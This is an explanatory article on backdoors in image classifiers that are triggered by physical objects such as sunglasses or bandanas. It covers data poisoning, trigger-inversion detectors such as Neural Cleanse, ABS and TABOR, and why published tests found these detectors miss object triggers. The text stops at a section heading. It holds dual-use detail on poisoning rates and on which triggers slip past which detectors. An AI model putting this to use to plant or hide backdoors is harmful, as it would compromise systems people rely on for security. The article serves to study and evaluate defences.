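# Why pixel-space trigger inversion misses backdoors triggered by real-world objects, and what can detect them instead

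## What is a backdoor triggered by a real-world object?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Research on backdoors has dealt mostly with image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a probability for each label, or class, in a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but assigns pictures containing the trigger to a target class, which the attacker chose in advance. A model with no planted backdoor is called a clean model. Some authors call backdoors "trojans".

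A company replaces its staff badges with a face recogniser at the door, in which each employee is a class. Someone has tampered with the recogniser so that it labels anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a director whose clearance opens most rooms. The sunglasses are the trigger and the director is the target class. This scenario comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted such backdoors in face recognisers and then photographed five friends wearing real glasses, from five angles each. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The rate depended on who wore the glasses. With the sunglasses, it reached 100% for two of the five people, while some photographs of the other three failed in every version of the experiment.

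Ordinary testing, such as a company checking its new door system on staff photographs, does not expose a backdoor of this kind. On faces without the trigger, a clean version of one recogniser was right 97.83% of the time, and the versions that Chen and colleagues had backdoored with glasses were right between 97.5% and 98% of the time.

### How poisoning plants the behaviour

The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding or relabelling training examples. The threat model in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) also covers attackers who interfere with the training process or change the model's parameters directly. Most work on object triggers studies poisoning, which has a simple mathematical form.

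Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the loss for a poisoned training set as the sum of a clean term and an attack term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack term}}$$

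θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The clean term runs over *n* clean examples, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a photograph and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its correct label. The attack term runs over *m* poisoned examples, where *x′<sub>j</sub>* is a photograph containing the trigger and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the target class, which is the same for all of them. ℓ is the loss on a single example. Wenger and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label it is being trained to produce. If the recogniser gives "director" a probability of 0.01 for a visitor in the sunglasses, that photograph adds about 4.6 to the attack term, compared with about 0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

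The poisoned photographs share the trigger object, which the clean ones lack, so one set of parameters can make both terms of the loss small. The model therefore stays accurate on ordinary pictures.

The formula has no symbol for the sunglasses. Training supplies *m* whole photographs and one label, and the model can reduce the attack term by learning any feature that separates those photographs from the rest. That feature is usually, but not always, the object the attacker intended. When Wenger and colleagues used clip-on earrings, which hang at the edge of the face where a face recogniser is least sensitive, the backdoor worked poorly and the models began to mislabel clean faces as the target. Their explanation is that the models had associated the target class with facial features that happened to occur in the poisoned photographs.

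The proportion *m*/(*n*+*m*), called the injection rate, varies widely between attacks. Wenger and colleagues found that most of their objects needed a rate of 15 to 25% in a small training set. Chen and colleagues got high success rates by adding around 50 images, digitally edited to include glasses, to some 600,000 clean ones. Someone searching the training data for poisoned examples may therefore be looking for a quarter of the images or for only about one in ten thousand.

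### Patches and objects

The best-studied trigger is a patch, a fixed pattern of pixels that someone digitally adds to an image. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives a square of white pixels as its example. In the simplest version, the square has the same position and pixel values in every image.

An object trigger is an ordinary thing in the photographed scene. Wenger and colleagues call a backdoor with such a trigger a physical backdoor, and some interpretability papers call it a natural-feature trojan. Chen and colleagues write *k* for the attacker's secret key and Σ(*k*) for the set of all images that the key generates. The attack success rate is the probability that the model outputs the attacker's target label, *y<sub>t</sub>*, for an image drawn from Σ(*k*). If the trigger is a patch, Σ(*k*) contains every clean picture with the same few pixels overwritten, whereas if it is a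 pair of sunglasses, Σ(*k*) contains every photograph anyone could take with those sunglasses in it. These photographs have no clean original, and no fixed set of pixel changes turns a clean picture into a triggering one.

As someone wearing the sunglasses walks up to the door, the sunglasses move across the camera image with the wearer's head, look larger as the wearer approaches, and change outline when the face turns. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) lists rotation, viewing angle, distance, lighting, and noise from cameras and image processing as sources of variation. Hair or a raised hand may also hide part of the sunglasses, and a second pair from the same shop will have different scratches and reflections. Xue and colleagues argue that the experiments of Wenger and colleagues favoured the attacker because the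 subjects faced the camera at a convenient distance. This criticism is partly fair. Most of the published evidence uses head-on faces, but Wenger and colleagues did photograph people indoors and outdoors against varied backgrounds, and a bandana still worked as a trigger 95% of the time in a small extra test on video.

An attacker can also trigger the backdoor without access to the image pipeline, for example by wearing sunglasses in front of the camera. To use a purely digital patch, the attacker would need that access to alter the image after the camera takes it and before the model receives it.

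The boundary between digital and physical triggers is not sharp. In an early demonstration that Wenger and colleagues describe, a model trained on a digital yellow square also misread a stop sign that carried a real yellow sticky note. Their own seven objects include dot stickers and white tape, which closely resemble digital patches. Digital triggers can also look like physical objects. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) build their triggers by pasting pictures of sunglasses, hats and false moustaches onto faces at a chosen location and scale. The pasted pixels have no real shadows or changes of pose, so these triggers are an easier test for a detector than photographs of people wearing the real objects.

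Objects other than the intended trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried the wrong glasses on their poisoned models and never got the target class. But when Wenger and colleagues tested models with a bandana backdoor, more than half of 26 other accessories, especially hats and headbands, triggered it more than 50% of the time. In their models with a sunglasses backdoor, only one of 15 other pairs had any effect. However, three of the ten people in the training set wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three and retrained, all 15 pairs triggered the backdoor every time. The model had learned from the clean photographs which eyewear to ignore. Chen and colleagues worked with 1,283 people, many of whom presumably wore glasses, which may explain why the wrong glasses never triggered their backdoors.

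The attacker chooses an object, but training determines how wide a range of similar objects will also trigger the backdoor. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people will notice the odd behaviour. White squares of pixels easily meet this condition, but bandanas and sunglasses are rare only in some places and seasons, so the owner of a backdoored model has a small chance of discovering the backdoor by accident.

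A trigger can also be a combination of objects. Raj and colleagues consider backdoors that activate only when a red hat and a blue bow tie appear together. If only one is present, the model answers correctly.

### How an object comes to be a trigger

The most direct way to plant such a backdoor is to train the model on real photographs of people wearing the object, with labels that name the target instead of the wearer. Few test sets exist, partly because collecting these photographs takes effort.

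An attacker can train this kind of backdoor with digitally edited images instead of photographs of the real object. Wenger and colleagues trained models on faces onto which they had pasted sunglasses or a bandana, then tested them on photographs of people wearing the real items. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. Finding no suspicious real photographs in the training set is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

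In other cases, the attacker changes the labels of existing pictures without adding new ones. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside many others, and found jeans, chain-link fences, wheels and chairs, among others. Such an object becomes a trigger when the pictures that contain it are relabeled. For example, a photograph of a table with a pencil on it is labeled "chair", as is every other picture with a pencil. The researchers wanted to provide test material without having to take thousands of new photographs. Inspecting the images alone may reveal little, because every pixel is authentic and only the labels are wrong.

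### What a defender holds, and what it can answer

Detection covers several tasks, and which ones a defender can attempt depends on what the defender has access to. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore sorts defences partly by the access they require.

| What the defender holds | Question it allows | At the company's door |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, usually with some clean images | Is this model backdoored? | The company buys a finished recogniser and inspects it before installation |
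| The training data | Which training images are poisoned? | The company trains its own recogniser on photographs that others collected |
| The running model and its live inputs | Does this input contain a trigger? | The system screens each face as it arrives |

The defender's access varies widely within the first row. Raj and colleagues assume the defender has the full network and a set of clean images, but no example of the trigger. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes a developer who can only submit images and read the model's answers, and who has a few clean samples from the same untrusted party that supplied the model. *ArcGen* (2025) also assumes the defender can only query the model, but knows in general terms what sort of data it was trained on, which is enough to train other models for comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* uses no images and queries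 only the model's final layers.

Defenses make assumptions about the trigger as well as about access. *DeBackdoor* assumes the defender knows some generic trigger templates, and the attacks it considers are patches, blended images, filters, warps and invisible changes. These are all edits to an image, so the list doesn't include a pair of sunglasses in the scene. NIST describes trigger reconstruction, the family of methods that includes pixel-space inversion, as assuming a trigger at a fixed location.

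Defenders who hold the training data also hold the poisoned photographs, but they have to find them. According to NIST, cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, so it helps little if only one photograph in ten thousand is poisoned. Defenders who screen live inputs have a picture of the trigger object, such as a pair of sunglasses, but only once the attack is under way. Wenger and colleagues tested existing detectors for all three questions and found that object triggers defeated every one.

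Someone inspecting a finished model never sees the trigger. The clean images contain no sunglasses, or none of the right kind, and the model's file doesn't list what the model responds to. Trigger inversion is meant for this situation, which also causes most of the difficulty with object triggers.

Detecting a backdoor is different from identifying its trigger. *ArcGen* aims only to determine whether a model has a backdoor. The defender in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* also wants to know the target class, which is useful because the company could then ask anyone the system recognises as the director for a second form of identification. Raj and colleagues go further and try to identify the accessory. Once the accessory is known, guards can watch for it, and the company can check the alarm by photographing a few people in the suspected sunglasses and seeing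 how the model classifies them.

Even then, the object a defender names may not be the one the attacker used. Raj and colleagues recovered accessories that activated the backdoor but didn't match the one used to plant it, much as hats and headbands activated the backdoor in the bandana models. A defender who reports "hat" for a bandana backdoor has not identified the attacker's object, but has still found one that activates the backdoor.

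## How does pixel-space trigger inversion work?

Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor using only the finished model and some clean inputs. For a face recogniser, it uses optimisation to find the smallest change to a set of clean photographs that makes the model identify nearly all of them as one particular employee, then repeats the search for each of the other employees. If a tiny change is enough for the director but not for anyone else, the director is probably the backdoor's target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) described the version on which most later methods build.

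Their reasoning starts from the attacker's own trigger. Suppose a white square of 16 pixels sends every image to the target class. The smallest change with that effect then can't be larger than 16 pixels, because the square itself is one such change. For a class without a backdoor, the change has to override the ordinary features of every image, which usually takes many more pixels. Wang and colleagues write this as

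$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where δ<sub>∀→t</sub> is the smallest change that moves every image into class *t*, and |*T<sub>t</sub>*| is the size of the planted trigger. The first inequality is true by definition, provided that the search can represent the trigger at all. The second is an expectation about how models behave, and it sometimes fails.

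### Reconstructing a trigger for one class

The search has two unknowns. The pattern, *d*, is a full-sized image that holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, *m*, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Blending both into a clean image *x* gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,d$$

calculated pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. If a pixel has brightness 200, the mask value is 0.25 and the pattern value is 0, the result is 150. An ordinary patch needs only zeros and ones, but the values in between let an optimiser change the mask gradually.

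The defender then picks a candidate class, *y<sub>t</sub>*, and solves

$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(\theta,\;(1-m)x+m\,d,\;y_t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

*X* is the defender's set of clean images, and ℓ is the same loss as in the poisoning formula. Poisoning changes the parameters, θ, but here the defender keeps θ fixed and adjusts *m* and *d*, which are the same for every image. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to the candidate class. The second term is a weight, λ, times the sum of all the mask values. If every mask value is 0 or 1, that sum is the number of replaced pixels.

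The optimisation starts with a random mask and pattern. At each step, the defender blends them into some clean images, runs the model, and calculates how a slight change in each mask and pattern value would affect the total. The defender then adjusts all the values slightly to lower the total, and repeats the process until they settle. These calculations require the model's parameters, so a company that can only submit photographs and read the answers can't use the method in this form.

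λ has to balance the two terms. If it is too high, an empty mask that changes no predictions minimises the loss, and if it is too low, the mask spreads over the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the optimisation so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as the candidate class. They found that detection wasn't sensitive to the exact threshold. Holding every class to the same success rate also makes the mask sizes comparable.

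The defender repeats the whole search for every class, which can be slow. On a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and their largest models would have taken up to 17 days. They found that about ten steps were enough to identify the classes with the smallest masks. Stopping early and finishing the search only for the top 100 of these and 100 random classes reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours.

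### Comparing the classes

The search always returns a mask, even for a clean model, so the defender has to decide whether any mask is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For mask sizes *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>N</sub>*, one per class, they take the median, calculate each size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class *i* is

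$$\mathrm{AI}_i=\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{med}_j\,|s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)|$$

A few extreme values barely move a median, so a backdoored class does not distort the baseline the defender compares it with. The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation if the mask sizes are normally distributed. An index of 2 therefore means that a mask's size is about two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

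Suppose the median mask size is 1,000, the MAD is 80, and the director's mask has a size of 60, which is 940 below the median. Dividing 940 by 1.4826 × 80 (about 118.6) gives an index of about 7.9, so the company flags the director's class.

The result depends heavily on how much the other classes' mask sizes vary. If the MAD were 340 instead of 80, the same mask of 60 would have an index of about 1.9 and pass. Since a mask can't be smaller than zero, no class can be flagged once the MAD exceeds about 34% of the median.

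Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This is only a rough guide. If the values were normally distributed, about 29 classes in the clean version of their 1,283-class model would fall that far below the median by chance, but none did.

### Detection rates on patches

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models against clean versions. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, in models that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two models were face recognisers with 2,622 classes from an earlier attack paper, with triggers covering 7% of the image. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean model was below 2. The method identified the correct target class in all six backdoored models, but it also flagged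 23 non-target classes in a 1,283-class model and one in a 2,622-class model.

For the four white squares, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the correct corner and was somewhat smaller than the original. On digits, for example, the mask had a size of 12, while the true square had 16 pixels. In the two borrowed models, the reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image and was about 6 and 11 times smaller than the attacker's trigger. It activated the backdoor, but its difference from the original mattered when the researchers tried to repair one of the models. After they disabled the 30% of neurons in a late layer that responded most to the reconstruction, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the models on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed triggers added was more effective, reducing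 the original triggers' success rates to 6.7% or less in all six models.

A larger test gave weaker results. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on models with backdoors triggered by patches and faint pixel patterns, most of them covering about 6% of the image. They counted a detection when the flagged classes included the true target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse detected 60–73% of the backdoored models when it had the full training set, depending on the network. With one image per class, it detected only 7–27%. With so few images, a small pattern may flip all of them into a class that has no backdoor. These rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure how often Neural Cleanse flags clean ones.

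Neural Cleanse missed larger triggers, but the size limit varied between experiments. In one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that it detected every patch covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. Wang and colleagues had used it to detect patches covering up to 18% of the image on digits and 39% on faces. The number of classes can't fully explain the difference, because the digit dataset and CIFAR-10 both have ten. Wang and colleagues argue that the largest detectable trigger depends on how much an image must change to move between classes that have no backdoor. CIFAR-10 images may need less change than digits.

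### The assumptions behind the search

Neural Cleanse works best when the backdoor has one fixed trigger that is small, stays in one place, changes the model's prediction on nearly every image and targets only one or a few classes. Both groups of researchers tested backdoors that lacked at least one of these properties.

| Assumption | Where it enters the method | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
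| One fixed pattern | The same *d* goes into every image | With photo filters as triggers, which change each image differently, the method detected 17–33% of backdoored models (Liu and colleagues) |
| One location | The same *m* applies to every image | With nine squares in nine positions, each sufficient alone, one run found only one (Wang and colleagues) |
| Small trigger | The search penalises large masks, and only small ones count as suspicious | On traffic signs 32 pixels wide, squares wider than 14 pixels no longer stood out (Wang and colleagues) |
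| Nearly every image flips | The search demands a success rate above 99% | A backdoor that affects only one original class requires a separate search for each pair of classes (Wang and colleagues) |
| Few target classes | The median class serves as the clean baseline | On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of 43 classes had backdoors (Wang and colleagues) |

More computation or a closer look at the masks can overcome some of these problems. When many classes had backdoors, the search still reconstructed the right triggers, and their masks were smaller than those of the clean classes. Only the outlier test failed, so a person inspecting the masks could have noticed the backdoors. With the nine squares, Wang and colleagues repeated detection and retraining three times, which brought the success rate of every square below 5%. They also found a backdoor that affected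 only one pair of digit classes by searching all pairs, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

More computation doesn't help pixel-space inversion recover a photo-filter trigger, because no single mask and pattern can describe the filter's effect on every image. The same is true of sunglasses photographed from different angles. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods rely on the assumption of a static pattern, and they propose searching over the model's inner activations instead.

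### Later versions of the search

Random starting values can lead Neural Cleanse to an ordinary feature of the target class instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model classify images with a yellow rectangle as airplanes. Across different starting values, the search found something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time, and otherwise a pattern that probably represented a wing. For the deer class, which had no backdoor, the search produced what looked like an antler.

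Their own method, ABS, narrows the search by looking first for neurons that the backdoor may have taken over. It requires as little as one clean image per class and proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean image. Choose one neuron, hold the rest of its layer fixed, and vary that neuron's activation while recording the score of every class. In the researchers' illustration, raising a neuron from 20 to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the answer to "car".
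2. Repeat this for the other neurons and images. Select the ten neurons that most consistently raise one class above all the others, whatever the image shows.
3. For each selected neuron, optimise a mask and pattern that activate it strongly, while leaving its neighbours unchanged and keeping the mask small. Then test the result on images that the optimisation didn't use.

If the reconstructed trigger flips nearly all the test images, the model is suspect. Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers usually flipped 90–100% of the test images, with a low of 77%. The highest figure for a clean model was 80%, partly because antler-like patterns made some clean models classify images as deer. In their comparison table, the ABS "detection rates" of 90–100% are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, while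 the Neural Cleanse figures are shares of models detected, so the two are not directly comparable.

ABS also depends on the assumptions that each target class has only one trigger and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to expose the backdoor.

*TABOR* (2019) keeps the search over masks and patterns but adds more regularisers, penalty terms that steer an optimiser away from implausible solutions. It draws these partly from methods for explaining a model's decisions, and adds a measure of trigger quality to reduce false alarms. *TABOR* reports that Neural Cleanse "almost completely fails" when the size, shape and location of the trigger vary. Wang and colleagues' own tests suggest that Neural Cleanse works better than this, since they had detected triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs as well as squares.

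Another change is in how computing time is divided among classes. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class corresponds to a machine, and the method gives more optimisation steps to the classes that look most promising so far. The paper reports outstanding performance on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

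All of these methods still optimise a mask and a pattern together. In 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, argued that this makes the problem unnecessarily hard, because the blend multiplies the two unknowns. Differentiating the blend shows why:

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial d}=m,\qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial m}=d-x$$

Where the mask is near zero, changing the pattern has almost no effect, so the optimiser gets little information about which colour would work there. Where the pattern matches the image, changing the mask has no effect either. The search can settle on a poor solution in which many pixels change slightly. Tao and colleagues found that a large share of Neural Cleanse's mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, and that setting too many of these to zero stopped the trigger from working.

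They removed the mask and optimised the pixel changes directly. Each colour value in the image gets two variables, one for brightening (*b<sub>p</sub>*) and one for darkening (*b<sub>n</sub>*):

$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n+1\big)\Big)$$

The clip operation keeps the result within the valid brightness range. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so each change tends to settle close to either zero or the maximum. A penalty on the total change pushes most pixels towards zero. If a single tanh covered both increases and decreases, zero change would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the optimiser is unlikely to settle.

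Tao and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse by using each to search for a pattern that would make a clean CIFAR-10 model label airplanes as dogs. The Neural Cleanse pattern altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the images, while theirs altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, their triggers were on average about a hundred times smaller than those from Neural Cleanse, and the search was about twice as fast.

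Tao and colleagues argue that smaller reconstructions make detection easier, because an exceptionally small trigger indicates a planted backdoor. But an optimiser that finds smaller triggers helps only if those for clean classes stay clearly larger than those for backdoored classes. The 39-pixel pattern came from a model with no planted backdoor and affected only one pair of classes, but it was smaller than the patches of about 61 pixels that Liu and colleagues had planted in images of the same size.

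### Failures on small, simple patches

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested detectors on the kind of backdoor they were designed for: a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image that flips images of every class. They first proved that the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse is useless for a model with two classes, such as a door system that answers only "employee" or "visitor". If the two mask sizes are *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, with *t*<sub>1</sub> the smaller, the median is halfway between them. Both sizes are then the same distance from the median, and that distance is also the MAD:

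$$\mathrm{AI}=\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826\times(t_2-t_1)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx0.67$$

With two classes, the index is 0.67 whether one mask is slightly smaller than the other or a thousand times smaller, so the model always passes. The index can exceed 2 with three classes, but only if the difference in size between the smallest and middle masks is at least about three times the difference between the middle and largest.

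Neural Cleanse also worked poorly on large, deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained eight pairs of models, each with one clean and one backdoored model, using four network designs on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one pair. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked more like features of the target class than like the patch. The researchers suggest that these networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct.

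With only one pair per setting, these results can't establish a failure rate. They also don't show that depth alone is responsible. Liu and colleagues had tested Neural Cleanse on a 110-layer network, using the full CIFAR-10 training set, and detected 73% of the backdoors. That network had 1.7 million parameters, while those Qiu and colleagues used had 33 to 43 million, so size may matter as much as depth.

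ABS failed for a different reason. Qiu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training images, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time even at the lower rates. ABS missed the backdoors at 11% and 1.5%, where its scores were close to those for clean models. The researchers suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across many, so no single neuron reveals it. Liu and colleagues had reported near-perfect scores for a set of models that included poisoning rates of 1% and 9%, but did not separate the scores by rate. Qiu and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' released code but could match those scores only in the most heavily poisoned models.

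## What happened when existing detectors were tested on object triggers?

Until 2020, researchers had evaluated Neural Cleanse and its main competitors only on digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues then tested four detectors on face recognisers with backdoors triggered by real objects, and all four did badly. Two years later, an overlapping team got similar results with jeans, chairs and other objects in public image collections. Much of the case against using inversion on object triggers depends on these two studies.

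### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger and colleagues used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers. In 535 of them, the volunteer wears no trigger object. In the other 2,670, the volunteer wears one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary face tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana, or clip-on earrings. Each volunteer is a class, roughly as in a face-recognition door system for a company with ten employees.

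There were too few photographs to train a face recogniser from scratch, so the researchers took three networks that already recognised faces (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet), replaced the final layer, and retrained only the last layers on the new pictures. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. The researchers repeated each attack with each of the ten people as the target class and averaged the results, so that no single choice of target would skew them.

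Six of the seven objects made reliable triggers. Their attack success rates were between 94% and 100% on every network, except that white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. The researchers therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that every object except the earrings exceeded 90%. The earrings reached 69% on VGG16, 58% on ResNet50 and 85% on DenseNet, where accuracy on clean faces fell to 63%. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%.

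Planting the backdoor usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Clean models were right 99–100% of the time. On VGG16, the six successful objects lowered this by at most two percentage points, but on the other two networks the dots and tattoos lowered it by 7 to 10 points. A company that knew how accurate its recogniser should be could notice a drop that large without a backdoor detector.

Sunglasses and bandanas still triggered the backdoor more than 95% of the time when the attack was extended from the original ten people to models with up to 500 classes. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop the attack.

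### Neural Cleanse

For the detector tests, the researchers excluded the earring trigger and kept the 25% poisoning rate. They ran the original Neural Cleanse code with the usual threshold, an anomaly index of 2. It flagged 60% of the models backdoored with dot stickers, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with a bandana or either tattoo.

These percentages are coarse. They are averages over ten target classes, which apparently means ten models per object, so one model is worth ten percentage points and the sunglasses result is a single detection. A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Neural Cleanse could really detect a quarter of all bandana backdoors, it would still miss ten in a row with probability

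$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.056$$

or about one time in eighteen. By the usual 95% standard, six detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Even these calculations treat the ten models as independent, although they share many of the same training photographs.

Neural Cleanse flagged about 10 of 60 models, or 17%, and this total is more informative than the separate scores. The gap between the dots and the three objects it never flagged is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between tape and sunglasses could easily be.

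Dots and tape, the objects that look most like digital patches, had the highest scores. Size explains the ranking less well. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of trigger characteristics, notes that large triggers can easily bypass Neural Cleanse, which could explain the bandana's rank. But Wenger and colleagues describe the tattoos as similar in size to the earrings, and Neural Cleanse missed every tattoo.

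One comparison missing from this experiment is a digital patch planted in the same recognisers at the same poisoning rate. Without it, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the objects and how much to Neural Cleanse. Liu and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse detected only 60–73% of backdoors with digital triggers on CIFAR-10, even with the full training set, so 60% for dot stickers may be close to its normal performance. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also notes that Neural Cleanse's search can settle on a poor solution and miss the patches it was designed to find. Neural Cleanse would probably not have detected every patch backdoor, but its detection rate would have to be very low for the bandana and tattoo results to be unremarkable.

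There is also no comparison with clean models. The 17% includes every model with an index above 2, even if the class that stood out was not the true target. If Neural Cleanse also flags one in ten clean ten-person recognisers, its only success with sunglasses could be a false alarm.

### Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP

The other three detectors check individual images instead of searching for a trigger. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned photographs in the training data, and STRIP screens live inputs. Their scores are therefore percentages of photographs, while Neural Cleanse's are percentages of models.

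| Object | Neural Cleanse: models flagged | Activation Clustering: poisoned photographs found | Spectral Signatures: poisoned photographs found | STRIP: triggering inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |

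Activation Clustering records how strongly each training photograph activates the neurons in a late layer, then groups photographs with similar activations, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form their own group. It flagged about half of the poisoned photographs but also 58–74% of the clean ones, so deleting everything it flagged would remove a larger share of the clean photographs than of the poisoned ones.

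Wenger and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to the use of real objects as triggers. A network may have already learned features of sunglasses or tape from ordinary pictures, so photographs with and without the trigger activate many of the same neurons. They report correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the activations for clean and triggering photographs, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones.

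This evidence is limited. The researchers say that digital triggers don't share the property, but they report no correlation for a digital trigger. According to the appendix, all the figures also come from a model with a sunglasses backdoor, in which only the sunglasses would be a trigger. If so, the one working trigger had the lowest correlation in both layers they measured, which counts against the explanation.

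Spectral Signatures uses the same kind of data. For each label, it finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the photographs that lie furthest along it. It found 41–45% of the poisoned photographs, and the researchers attribute its failure to the same overlap in activations. Deleting the flagged photographs and retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

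The deletion may have achieved so little because too many poisoned photographs remained. If 25 of every 100 training photographs are poisoned and the detector removes 42% of those, 14 or 15 are left. They make up at least 16% of the reduced training set, and Wenger and colleagues had found that 15–25% was enough to plant most of these backdoors. At such high poisoning rates, a detector has to find nearly all the poisoned photographs for deletion to help.

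The poisoning rate may have hurt both methods in another way. The training set held about 430 clean photographs, or 43 per person, so a 25% rate means roughly 143 poisoned photographs, all with the target's label. Under that label, poisoned photographs outnumbered clean ones by more than three to one. Methods that look for a suspicious minority are likely to pick out the wrong group in this situation, which would fit the high share of clean photographs that Activation Clustering flagged. This problem doesn't depend on the trigger being an object, so a white square at the same rate might also have gone undetected.

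STRIP checks inputs while the system is running. It blends each incoming picture with several random clean ones and flags the input if the model keeps giving the same answer, because a strong trigger should dominate the rest of the picture. When Wenger and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs, it caught between 11% and 41% of the triggering photographs, depending on the object. They explain that a bright, distinctive digital pattern remains visible in the blend, whereas a real object fades into the other face.

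The recogniser at the company's door would stop someone in the trigger sunglasses about 41% of the time, compared with 5% for everyone else. That is poor for a security system, but a guard who saw several alarms for the same visitor would have a reason to look more closely. STRIP was least effective on the outline tattoo, which has little area and few strong colours to survive the blending.

### Jeans, chairs and chain-link fences

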